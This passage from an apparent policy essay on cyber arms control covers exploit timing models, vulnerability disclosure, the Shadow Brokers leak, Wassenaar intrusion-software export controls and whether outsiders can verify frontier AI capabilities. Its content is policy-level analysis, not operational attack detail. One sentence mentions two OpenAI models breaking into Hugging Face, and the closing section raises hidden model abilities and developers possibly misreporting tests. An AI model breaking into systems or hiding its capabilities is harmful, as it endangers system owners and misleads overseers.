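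The disagreement between the 2017 studies makes little difference to this decision. The best threshold in the example is 4 if 5.7% of unused tools are lost each year, as RAND's figure suggests, and 3 if 21.9% are lost, the rate at which people rediscovered Android flaws. It drops to 2 only when yearly losses pass about 30%.

A complicated weapon can reach that level even if each flaw is likely to last. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, used four zero-days. If a weapon needs four flaws and each has an independent 90% chance of lasting the year, the chance that all four last is only 66%. Axelrod and Iliev infer that Stuxnet had low persistence. Its makers also took great care to hide it, and it went undetected for 17 months. Under the model, the best choice is to use a weapon at once when persistence is low and both stealth and stakes are high, which is apparently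 what the attackers did.

The model fits Stuxnet well, but Axelrod and Iliev estimated Stuxnet's persistence and stealth after the event, so the case illustrates the model more than it tests it. An academic writing on a University of Kent blog complained that using the model requires guessing some probabilities and measuring things that nobody can measure, such as an attack's effect. That is a fair objection to using the formula to schedule an attack. The direction of the result is more reliable than the numbers, because it depends only on the assumption that waiting carries a risk.

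Suppose a treaty obliges owners to declare their exploits next year, and every declared exploit will stop working. P and S are then both zero, the formula reduces to V = pG, and the best threshold in the example is 1. The owner should use the exploit this year, whatever the stakes. In practice, an attack on the eve of a treaty would do the attacker heavy political damage, and Axelrod and Iliev say that an owner should subtract such damage from G. But a long delay between signing and declaring would give each side a reason to use its exploits before losing them, and to fear that the other would do the same.

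### More searching, slow repairs

Both 2017 studies describe a time when people did most of the searching for vulnerabilities, helped by fuzzers, programs that feed junk data into software to make it crash. Axelrod and Iliev, concerned about the growing market for zero-days, had already considered what would happen if the search intensified. More searching makes rediscovery more likely, which lowers persistence and leads owners to use their tools sooner and at lower stakes.

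AI has since intensified the search far more. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too.

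These counts don't measure how often two parties find the same flaw, but there is reason to expect this to happen more. Herr and colleagues note that when a tool is widely available, malicious groups are more likely to search with it too. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private and public researchers rarely found the same flaws because they used different methods and looked for different things. If rival agencies now search the same code with similar AI models, they may well find more of the same flaws.

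Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed. Some of the reports may be recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without the ledger showing it. Still, if an agency had an exploit for one of the unfixed flaws, the flaw would no longer be secret but the exploit would still work. If the agency learned of the report, it would also know that it had little time left to use the exploit, and under the model that is when it has most reason to attack.

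### Disarming by telling the manufacturer

Because exploits are perishable, governments lose a lot by declaring them, but they can also disarm simply by reporting a flaw to the software's maker. Once operators have installed the patch, nobody can use that flaw against them, including the government that reported it, rival states and criminals. Anyone with a copy of the software can test whether the patch works, so nobody has to inspect a military network to confirm that the exploit no longer works.

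In *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice*, a paper for a European Union consortium of research institutes, Benincasa (2026) argues that this is one of the most realistic forms of cyber disarmament. Governments can do it alone, by changing how their own agencies decide which flaws to report. In the United States, officials from several agencies weigh each flaw's value for spying against the danger of leaving it open. The Dutch policy, "disclose, unless", presumes that the government will report a flaw, with narrow exceptions for national security and law enforcement. Britain also has a process, but has published little about how it works in practice.

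Benincasa acknowledges that he uses the word disarmament loosely. Even if every government reported every flaw, attackers could still trick employees, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with suppliers. The EU has no authority over its members' intelligence agencies, so he recommends shared principles and better legal protection for independent researchers rather than a common rule on which flaws agencies may keep secret.

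Reporting a flaw can also create new dangers before it removes old ones. Since September 2026, an EU law has required manufacturers to notify public authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. While the law was under discussion, senior figures from more than 50 organisations warned in an open letter that it could give many government bodies access to a live list of unfixed flaws. Such a list would be valuable to any attacker who obtained it. Some flaws are never patched because the maker no longer maintains the software. Publishing the details of one of these flaws, which Ablon and Bogart call "immortal", would give everyone a weapon that keeps working.

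A larger problem with disclosure as a substitute for arms control is that a patch proves a government has given up one flaw but doesn't show how many it still has. Benincasa notes that governments rarely publish the results of their decisions on whether to disclose flaws, so a rival can't tell whether an agency reports nine flaws in ten or one in ten.

Reporting a flaw disarms others only if they had it too. If overlap is as low as RAND found, a government that reported its whole stock would mostly be disarming itself. Ablon and Bogart set out the case for keeping flaws secret on this basis. If flaws are plentiful, attackers can replace the one that a patch removes, and if they are scarce, a rival is unlikely to have found the same one. The case for reporting is that even a small chance that an adversary has the flaw may be too much when millions of people use the software. If AI raises the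 overlap, the case for reporting gets stronger, because a secret flaw is then worth less to its owner and a patch takes more weapons away from others.

*Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (Reinhold, 2023) presents ExTRUST, a scheme that tries to directly identify flaws known to more than one state. Each state describes its flaws in a standard form and turns the descriptions into coded identifiers. The system compares the lists and reveals only the entries that match. The states can then report those shared flaws to the makers of the affected products. One version runs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can secretly alter. Another uses multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs.

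A state that learns its rival has the same flaw knows that its own computers are at risk, so it has more reason to want a patch than if it alone knew of the flaw. But reporting shared flaws might reduce stockpiles only slightly. If two agencies each entered 100 flaws and had six in common, each would still have 94 after reporting those six.

ExTRUST also can't establish that a list is complete, because a state can leave out whatever it most wants to keep. Two agencies might describe the same flaw differently and miss a match. A dishonest state might enter guesses about flaws it hadn't found to see which ones its rival held, unless the identifiers were too detailed to guess. The scheme would help least with the grid-exploit ban. Where the two countries' grids run on different equipment, an exploit against one side's controllers would probably appear on only one list, if its owner entered it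 at all, so the scheme wouldn't reveal it.

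## Can copies of a cyber weapon be counted or destroyed?

A government that can't find out which flaws a rival knows might still hope to count the rival's weapons and watch it destroy the ones it has agreed to give up. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with each other's missiles.

### How inspectors counted missiles down to zero

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides exchanged lists of their missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019), inspectors visited the sites to check the lists 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles, and American inspectors watched each one being destroyed, according to an official history on the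 Federation of American Scientists website. Soviet crews blew up the last two in May 1991 in front of inspectors and journalists.

The inspectors' task comes down to a sum:

missiles left = declared + hidden + built since − destroyed

The two sides had some way to check every term. Inspectors confirmed the declared number of missiles during early visits and the number destroyed at the demolition sites. The treaty also provided for continuous monitoring of former missile factories, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's summary, so neither side could secretly build replacements there. Each side could look for hidden missiles with satellites and up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at listed sites.

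The treaty collapsed despite these checks. The right to inspect ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of producing and testing a new missile of the banned type. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The American case rested partly on test flights. Daniel Coats, then director of national intelligence, said Russia had flown the missile more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and a shorter distance from a mobile one, and that each test was legal but together they allowed Russia to develop a banned weapon. Even a state that is cheating has to flight-test a new missile, and other countries can observe those tests.

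### Why the sum fails for a file

Counting works for objects that are expensive to make and hard to hide. The expense prevents a side that destroys a thousand from replacing them within a week, so the count stays accurate for a while. Because the objects are hard to hide, the number declared is close to the number that exists.

Inspectors cannot count the copies of a cyber weapon or be sure that all of them have been destroyed. Anyone who has an exploit can copy it in seconds, so the number of copies can rise at any moment, and there is no factory to watch. Each copy fits on a memory card, so any number could be hidden.

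Limiting the number of copies would also do little to restrain a state, because anyone with one copy of an exploit can make as many as an attack needs. An extra copy therefore adds almost nothing, unlike an extra missile, which can destroy another target. Negotiators could limit the number of different exploits instead, but inspectors would then have to decide when two files are the same weapon. Programmers can alter a tool slightly and produce a file that looks new, and an inspector would have to read both versions to tell whether they are the same.

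Destruction has the same weakness. If the Soviet Union had hidden 18 of its 1,846 missiles, it would have kept about 1% of the force, but a state that destroys 99 of 100 copies of an exploit keeps the whole capability. Under the grid-exploit ban, an officer could delete an exploit or shred the disk in front of an inspector, and the inspector would learn only that this disk no longer holds it.

### The Shadow Brokers

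The owner of a cyber weapon can hide copies of it, but copies can also exist without the owner's knowledge, as the theft of the NSA's tools shows.

The Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA tools from the summer of 2016 into 2017, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team for the European Union's institutions, dates the release of one bundle to 14 April 2017, a month after Microsoft patched the flaw that EternalBlue used.

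| Date | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft issues the patch | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish the tools | 31 |
| 25 April 2017 | Reports of more than 200,000 machines compromised with one of the tools | 42 |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry begins | 59 |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya begins | 105 |

The April figure comes from the security company mnemonic (2017). WannaCry, which locked computers and demanded a ransom, then hit more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England and caused an estimated 19,000 appointments to be cancelled. The health department later put the cost to the NHS at £92 million, which it called a broad estimate, according to ITPro's *WannaCry cost the NHS £92 million, report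 estimates*. Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. In December the White House (2017) attributed the attack to North Korea.

NotPetya spread from Ukraine and did more damage. It cost the shipping company Maersk roughly $300 million, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2018), which links the malware's spread to a flaw made public by the NSA leak. A hospital group in Pennsylvania lost its most important computer systems for about a week. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* gives worldwide estimates of up to $10 billion. Such totals are rough because they depend on how analysts value lost business, but the losses of single companies show that the damage was very large. In 2020, the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other hacks.

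In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison conveys the danger, but a missile's owner can see that it is missing and work out roughly when it was taken, whereas copying a cyber weapon leaves the original in place. Fifteen months into an investigation by the NSA and the FBI, officials still didn't know whether a hacker had broken in, an insider had leaked the tools, or both, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*.

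The security company Symantec found that hackers linked to China were using NSA tools by March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published them. It thought the hackers had probably copied the tools after seeing the NSA use them, although an insider might have passed them on (CBS News, *Hackers linked to China repurposed NSA's cyberweapons, report says*). If Symantec is right, using a weapon can give the other side a copy. Even a government that honestly declared every exploit it held could not say how many copies existed or who had them.

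### Copies spread faster than patches

Microsoft had patched most of the Windows flaws in the April release a month earlier. The release looked like one of the most damaging in years until the patches came to light. The next day, four weeks before WannaCry began, Hackett (2017) wrote in *Data Sheet* that it had landed "with the soft thud of a dud".

The patch worked, but many organisations hadn't installed it. The National Audit Office found that every infected NHS organisation was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and the health service's technology agency had sent urgent alerts in March and April.

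A leak therefore spreads an exploit immediately, while patches make it useless only gradually. As an invented example, suppose three groups hold an exploit that works on every machine they want to attack. After a leak, 300 groups have it, and patches gradually protect 70% of the machines. Each group can then reach only 30% as many targets, but there are 100 times as many groups. A leak can thus make a weapon less valuable to its owner and more dangerous to everyone else. Once nearly every machine is patched, even copies nobody knew about are useless, a result an inspector could not achieve by watching an officer delete files.

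Patching starts only if someone notices the copying. In 2016, the China-linked group used the NSA tools together with another Windows flaw that Microsoft didn't know about, according to Symantec's *Buckeye*, which is named after the company's label for the group. Symantec later found and reported the flaw, and Microsoft patched it in March 2019, so at least one rival had known about it for about three years before the patch.

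Perishability also discourages owners from sharing. In *Why NATO Countries Don't Share Cyber Weapons*, Smeets warns new cyber commands not to expect much help from allies. An ally could easily copy an exploit, but if it used the exploit carelessly, the original owner would lose it too. Owners therefore have good reason to limit copying, but they can't enforce this once someone else has a copy.

### What an attacker needs besides code

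Copying a file doesn't copy the people who know how to use it. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) summarises his book *No Shortcuts*, which divides a cyber force into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. He ranks people first. Besides programmers, a force needs linguists, lawyers, analysts who understand the target organisation, and planners who choose targets and judge the likely side effects.

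How much of this an attacker needs depends on the attack. In the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets compares cyberattacks to stealing a handbag from a car. Anyone with a hammer can take one from a parked car on a quiet night, but taking one from a particular moving car at 2 pm requires planning and a team. Stuxnet was closer to the second. By Smeets's account, its makers tested the code on a replica of part of the Iranian enrichment plant, built with centrifuges from Libya, and needed nuclear specialists to do it properly.

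The Shadow Brokers case partly supports this view. Anyone could download the published tools, yet the two most damaging outbreaks, WannaCry and NotPetya, came from state hackers who already had teams. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), the officers accused over NotPetya belonged to a unit that had also attacked Ukraine's electricity grid. Fortune (2017) reported that criminals sold other leaked tools on underground forums, but that these seemed to do less damage than WannaCry. But WannaCry still disrupted a third of England's NHS trusts, even though, as Smeets points out, it was poorly made and earned its makers very little. A shortage of skill limits attacks that must hit one target at a chosen time much more than attacks that can hit anyone.

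A deliberate attack on a rival's grid is normally the harder kind, so limiting the scarce inputs might seem better than limiting exploits. Those inputs may also matter more. Smeets describes how the Russian group known as Sandworm used a known flaw in protective equipment when it blacked out parts of Ukraine in December 2016. The attackers needed to understand the substation more than they needed an undisclosed flaw.

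### Could inspectors watch the scarce inputs?

Rowe, Garfinkel and colleagues (2011) argued in *Challenges in Monitoring Cyberarms Compliance* that cyber weapons were no longer a "cottage industry". Developers now needed substantial infrastructure to find flaws and targets, gain access, and run and conceal attacks, and inspectors could look for the traces it left. The paper compared cyber weapons to chemical weapons, whose ingredients also have civilian uses. In Iraq in the 1990s, UN inspectors found airlocks in supposed food factories. The airlocks were suspicious because food factories have little use for them, but they didn't prove that anyone had made weapons there.

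The equivalent clues on a computer might include stolen source code, tools for disguising programs, or detailed maps of a rival's networks. To show that a search could be quick, Rowe and colleagues scored 325 Windows disks for signs of concealment, such as odd file names. The analysis took a few seconds per disk and flagged several as unusual, most of which turned out to be suspicious. They proposed that inspectors work on site with automated tools, using devices that prevent inspectors from planting anything on the disks.

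The experiment suggests that inspections could be fast, but it provides little evidence of how well they would work on an agency that expects them. The disks came from a general collection gathered around the world, and an agency could give its files ordinary names. Inspectors would also need passwords to secret systems, which raises the disclosure problem again. Rowe and colleagues suggest letting the inspected state put some areas off limits, but that would give it somewhere to keep the exploits.

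They also hoped to detect weapons being tested. Because cyber weapons are unreliable, they argued, states will try them on real targets first, and an international body could watch for these trials from monitoring points on major networks. Such a trial is the nearest equivalent to a missile's test flight, but it is harder to recognize because it may look like crime or spying. Some of the most careful testing also happens out of sight, as when the makers of Stuxnet tested it on their own replica of its target.

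The inputs that Smeets describes are no easier to count. Nakayama (2023) writes in *No shortcuts*, a review of the book, that more than 40 states have publicly set up cyber commands, but only a few, including the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, actively carry out operations. A headcount would therefore include many inactive units and miss contractors and any staff whom a government had moved to another agency.

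Some infrastructure is also very cheap. Smeets notes that the Russian group Fancy Bear spent a little over $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. Attackers often abandon such servers after an operation fails. Practice networks, known as cyber ranges, last longer, but companies also use them to train defenders. A full-size copy of a rival's substation would be more revealing, though a power company that used the same equipment could have an innocent reason to build one.

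Nobody has built an arms control regime on these inputs, partly because they are hard to measure. Another reason is that such a regime would limit the size of a cyber force but couldn't show whether that force held an exploit for a power grid. It would also restrict espionage, which governments have shown little interest in giving up. Rowe and colleagues expected a treaty to take decades to negotiate and conceded that inspections couldn't stop states from developing cyber weapons.

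The inputs may not stay scarce either. In 2022, Smeets ranked people first among these inputs. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did work that a cyber command would have given to its bug hunters and operators. If models do more of this work, counting staff will reveal less about what a state can do, and counting the chips that run the models may reveal more.

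## What did the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software achieve?

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, added certain hacking tools to the list of goods that companies need a licence to export. The controls don't limit which hacking tools a government builds, holds or uses, or give anyone the right to inspect an arsenal. But they forced governments to define a hacking tool in writing and then apply the definition to real products, which negotiators of a ban on exploits would also have to do.

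### Who decides, and what the lists cover

The Wassenaar Arrangement, established in 1996, replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee of 17 states that tried to keep weapons from the Soviet bloc and China. In *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) point out that COCOM members could block one another's exports, but Wassenaar members cannot.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members include the United States, Russia, Ukraine, India and almost every EU country. They maintain one list of weapons and another of dual-use goods, and can change either only by consensus. Each government then writes the changes into its own law. Exporters have to describe the product, the buyer and the intended use, and national officials approve or refuse the sale. Members tell one another when they refuse to license a dual-use export to a non-member. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial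 Spyware Through Export Controls*, stresses that the Arrangement covers only transfers, not development, production, possession or use.

Licensing largely avoids the disclosure constraint, because exporters describe their products to their own government, not to a rival. For the same reason, it can't reassure a rival. An agency needs no export licence for an exploit it writes itself or buys at home, because the exploit never crosses a border.

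### The 2013 additions

Human rights groups pressed for the controls. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, the archives of fallen governments showed that North American and European companies had sold surveillance technology to repressive security services. Existing rules did not cover some of these products, according to *Internet Freedom and Export Controls* (2016), testimony published by the Carnegie Endowment. Britain and France had both faced criticism for allowing such exports, and each proposed an addition to the Wassenaar control list.

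In December 2013 the Wassenaar members adopted two controls. One covers systems that search and index traffic on a national internet network, and it caused little argument. The other concerns "intrusion software", and governments, companies and researchers argued about it for years. The campaign group Privacy International cautiously welcomed both in a statement carried by IFEX, a network of free-expression groups.

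Just Security's *Changes to Export Control Arrangement Apply to Computer Exploits and More* reproduces the definition of intrusion software. First, the software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's "protective countermeasures". Second, it must either extract or alter data, or change a program's "standard execution path" so that the program runs instructions from outside. Many exploits meet both conditions, since they get past a defence and then make a program run the attacker's code.

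The members did not put intrusion software itself on the list. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) records three new entries that use the definition:

- 4.A.5 covers systems, equipment and components specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software.
- 4.D.4 covers software specially designed for the same purposes.
- 4.E.1.c covers the technology required to develop intrusion software.

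The first two entries therefore cover the toolkit a company sells to a police force, but not the code that ends up on a suspect's phone. This makes sense because a control on the code itself could have applied to a victim who carried an infected phone across a border. The third entry is much broader. In export control, "technology" includes technical data and instruction, so a researcher who explains how to exploit a flaw may be exporting technology. The digital rights group Access Now thought the controls were poorly understood partly because the definition of intrusion software was separate from the items that needed a licence.

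### One bug report under three sets of rules

Suppose a researcher in the United States finds a flaw in a program made by a German company. She writes a short exploit to prove the flaw is real and emails it to the company with an explanation of how it works.

Under the 2013 text, a researcher's exploit counted as intrusion software if it defeated one of the target program's defences. The exploit was not itself controlled, but her explanation of it might have counted as controlled technology for developing intrusion software. Officials did not mean to control reports of flaws to vendors. Briefing slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement list bug bounty reports, which researchers send to companies that pay for news of flaws, as not controlled, along with malware samples and open-source software for penetration testing. But the 2013 text contained no exemption for a private report to a vendor.

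The first American attempt to apply the text would have made the researcher's position worse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. It counted "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as controlled technology, so she would probably have needed a licence before sending her email. Officials would have looked favourably on some exports to friendly countries, but by default they would have refused a licence for anything with "zero-day exploit capabilities". This would have included her exploit, because the vendor did not yet know of the flaw. Officials could also have demanded the relevant source code, so she might have had to show the exploit to her own government before the vendor could fix the flaw.

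Since 2017 the Wassenaar text has allowed a researcher to send a vulnerability report abroad without a licence. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists* records new notes that exempt "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the control on technology. She may still need a licence to send the same material to a foreign company that wants to test a client's network and has no plan to report the flaw. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes this case as still uncertain.

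### Why security researchers objected

A security researcher who writes as Halvar Flake opposed the controls in a blog post, *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security* (2015). Researchers have to build a working attack to prove that a flaw is dangerous, and they routinely share such code with colleagues in other countries. Flake, who lived in Switzerland and sometimes carried exploits across borders, argued that vague rules would give governments power over people like him even if officials rarely enforced them.

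Flake illustrates this with Bob, a researcher in the imaginary country of Elbonia, who reports browser flaws to a vendor in the United States. Intelligence officers invite Bob for coffee and tell him he has been breaking export law. They add that future permits will be easy to get if he waits three months before reporting each flaw, while their service uses his exploits. The threat works because exploits are perishable. For each week Bob delays his report, the service keeps a working exploit and the browser's users go without a patch.

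Flake also argued from history that governments in the 1990s used export licences to push companies towards weaker encryption, and that some systems are still less secure as a result. Ruohonen and Kimppa describe how Wassenaar members added strong encryption to the list in 1998, but the EU and then the United States relaxed their rules within a few years.

Some of Flake's fears look overstated. He warned that researchers might no longer be able to send malware samples abroad, but the Wassenaar briefing slides list samples among the things that need no licence. EU governments put the 2013 text on their own list in 2014 without a comparable backlash. According to Korzak, Europeans agreed that export control should include human rights protections and argued about how far to strengthen them. The broad American reading of the text therefore probably explains much of the anger. The Carnegie Endowment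 testimony also concludes that the proposed rule went beyond the Wassenaar wording.

But the wording had faults. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, reports that Symantec, FireEye and other security companies thought the definition covered some of their defensive products, which hook into a system and modify its code. Human rights and internet freedom groups, including some that had campaigned for controls, joined the industry in opposing the American proposal.

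### The American retreat

The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal in 2015. On 1 March 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, announced that the United States would ask the other members to drop the control on technology. Most of them had already put it into their own law, and that December the American delegation failed to persuade them even to narrow its wording.

The delegation had more success in December 2017, when the members exempted disclosure and incident response. They also narrowed the control on software, which had covered anything specially designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software, by limiting it to "command and control". Dechert's *Export Controls* (2017), a law firm's summary of the changes, describes another exemption, for updates that run only with the permission of a system's owner or administrator. Katie Moussouris, a security professional who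 advised the delegation, praised the changes as fixes for the industry's complaints.

The members kept the definition of intrusion software but exempted technology shared for either of two purposes. This protects researchers like the one in the example, but it makes the rule depend on the sender's purpose, which is harder to check than what a program does. The members seem to have recognized this difficulty, because they added a note preserving each government's right to check that exporters comply.

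The United States put the amended controls into its own rules in 2021, eight years after agreeing to the original ones. A US licence exception now allows most exports for legitimate security work to most destinations.

### Licences, refusals and departures

The best public data come from the EU. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), another SIPRI study, compiles the number of licences that EU governments reported for two kinds of tool. The 2022 figures are for applications, not licences.

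| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems for intrusion software | 7 | 25 | 16 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| Mobile phone interception or jamming equipment | 98 | 111 | 168 | 127 | 31 | 24 | 96 | 216 |

EU governments sometimes refused licences. In 2017, the only year with a breakdown of refusals, they refused 13 licences for intrusion software systems and granted 16. For phone interception equipment, they refused 20 and granted 168. The intrusion software controls therefore stopped some sales, or at least made them illegal.

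The figures don't show which products officials stopped companies from exporting, and some may have been advanced penetration-testing tools rather than spyware. They also don't show how many exporters never applied for a licence. From 2015 to 2021, governments granted 655 licences for phone interception equipment and only 90 for intrusion software systems. That may be because the market for intrusion software is smaller, but companies can also send software abroad without going through customs. Only 14 member states supplied data for 2022.

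Some companies changed their behaviour. VUPEN, which sold zero-days to the NSA, responded to the 2013 additions by saying it would supply only approved government agencies in approved countries. FinFisher reportedly moved work on its FinSpy spyware to offices in countries outside the Arrangement. Bromley and Maletta add that other companies stayed and tried to comply. One European maker of network surveillance systems saw an advantage in the controls because they could bring more support from its government.

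How well the controls worked also depended on the officials who applied them. Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold the kind of software the members meant to control. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its files, which revealed clients in more than 20 countries, including Sudan. A Symantec vice-president told the US Congress in 2016 that Italy had given Hacking Team a blanket licence to export its products around the world.

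The United States later took a different approach and targeted individual companies. In 2021 it put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, on its Entity List, which means that suppliers need a licence to provide the company with American technology. It added four companies connected with the Predator spyware in 2023, and followed with financial sanctions in 2024. Bromley and Maletta write that observers widely credit these measures with a significant effect on the companies. Officials list a company for what it has done, so they don't need to define which code counts as a weapon. But listing works only against a supplier that officials can identify and that depends on American business.

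### Which difficulties came from the code itself?

The longest argument, over security research, arose because attackers and defenders use the same techniques, a problem Vaynman and Volpe call low distinguishability. It had little to do with secrecy, perishability or copying. Korzak's first lesson is related: export officials were used to weighing trade against security, but here they also had to consider network defenders' needs and human rights. Better drafting helped, as the 2017 exemptions show, but it came late. Korzak's second lesson is that the controversy delayed international progress for years.

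The wording of the controls also explains some of the gaps. Korzak says they cover only a very small part of the spyware market. Members later added digital forensics tools that meet a detailed technical description; these tools extract data from seized phones and computers. Bromley and Maletta counted at least 15 companies in the EU that supply forensics tools, yet EU governments reported only two licences or applications for 2021 and 2022 together, probably because many products fall outside the description. Since 2021 EU governments have been able to demand a licence for unlisted surveillance tools that may serve repression, but as of March 2026 Bromley and Brockmann knew of no case in which a government had notified an exporter under this power. Ten countries have adopted their own licence requirements for such tools, according to the law firm Wikborg Rein, up from five in October 2024.

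Wording the controls better can only partly solve the problem that copying causes. A company can run the software on its own servers and let the customer log in, instead of sending a file. Bromley and Brockmann report that governments disagree about who the exporter is in such a case, and about whether using software without downloading it counts as an export. Hackers for hire are even harder to control, because they may sell only the stolen data and never transfer a tool. Copying also makes it cheaper for a software company to move abroad, as FinFisher reportedly did, because it has no factory to leave behind.

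Because exploits are perishable, licensing delays hindered the people who wanted flaws fixed. An application for a machine tool can wait a few months without harming anyone, but a delayed bug report leaves users exposed. An application that includes source code also lets the government use the exploit first. The 2017 exemption removes these problems for reports to vendors. Companies that sell exploits still face them, although those whose customers are governments may mind less.

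Secrecy matters most in enforcement. Licensing officers know only about the exports companies declare, and Bromley and Brockmann write that many suppliers seem to avoid conferences where they might attract attention. In one country, officials identified likely exporters by asking their own military and police which companies sold them surveillance tools. They could do this because their government was itself a customer, an advantage an inspector from a rival state would not have.

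### Who is outside?

Korzak's third lesson concerns the Arrangement's limits, including its membership. Israel and China do not belong to it, but SIPRI's count of spyware makers suggests that non-membership matters less than the membership list alone would indicate. Bromley and Maletta identified 43 such companies in August 2025, 18 of them in countries outside the Arrangement: eleven in Israel, two each in China and the United Arab Emirates, and one each in Cyprus, North Macedonia and Singapore. All of these countries except China apply the Wassenaar list anyway, directly or through the EU's version. The number for China may be too low, since there is less public information about its companies.

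A larger problem is that governments apply the same list differently. Israel's controls on intrusion software are looser than the 2013 text, according to Korzak, and Italy belonged to the Arrangement when it gave Hacking Team its blanket licence. Wider membership would not have prevented either, because every member keeps the right to make its own decisions. Adding members would also make consensus harder. Russia and Ukraine both belong to the Arrangement, and since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members have reportedly found it harder to agree on new controls for emerging technologies.

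Some governments have therefore begun to work outside the Arrangement. France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with commercial hacking tools, including spyware, hacking services and the trade in exploits. Its code of practice for states, adopted in April 2025, is non-binding. The code covers how governments develop, buy and use these tools as well as how companies export them, so it covers activities that Wassenaar does not. States that support it promise, among other things, to consider the risk of repression when they license exports and to license them only for a specific user and a lawful purpose.

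Bromley and Brockmann list 27 supporters, including the United States, Germany and Italy. Israel, India, China and Russia are not among them. SIPRI counts 43 companies that make spyware, of which 15 are based in supporting countries, including nine in Italy. Many of the guide's recommendations are basic. For example, it urges governments to publish guidance on what the intrusion software entries cover. Only Britain had done so in a dedicated document, in 2015.

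## Can outsiders tell what a frontier AI model can do?

The developer of a frontier AI model knows less about what its product can do than a company that sells a hacking tool does. The company can tell a licensing officer what the tool does because its programmers wrote it for that purpose. The AI developer trains its model on a very large amount of material and then runs tests to find out what the model has learned.

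Outsiders may misjudge a developer's models for three reasons. The developer may have a model it has never announced. An announced model may have abilities that even the developer has not found. And outsiders may be unable to tell whether the developer reports its test results honestly.

States keep cyber weapons secret too, as the NSA did with EternalBlue, but the NSA knew what EternalBlue did. A state may misjudge how far an attack will spread, but it usually knows which flaw its exploit uses and what access the exploit gives. A rival that doubted the state's description could run the exploit on a vulnerable machine, although the rival would then learn the secret. By contrast, no single trial can settle what a general-purpose model can do. If a model passes a test, it almost certainly has the ability being tested, but it may have that ability and still fail.

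### Models that nobody has announced

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased internal model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the papers fall into 372 families of results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The same model had produced the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that OpenAI published in September. A rival government that judged OpenAI by the models on sale that autumn would have underrated it, and could learn of the stronger model only because OpenAI chose to publish the results.

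In an earlier case, OpenAI had a version of its Astra model that could do research mathematics at least five weeks before its customers did. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released by 1 August, credits the results to an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) dates the public release of GPT-6 Astra to the week of 8 September.

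Outsiders can still use the results to establish a minimum for what the model can do. Many of the October proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, so anyone can confirm them without seeing the model. But published successes cannot establish a maximum, which a party to a restraint agreement would more often need. Such a party might want assurance, for example, that a rival's model cannot break into a power company's network.

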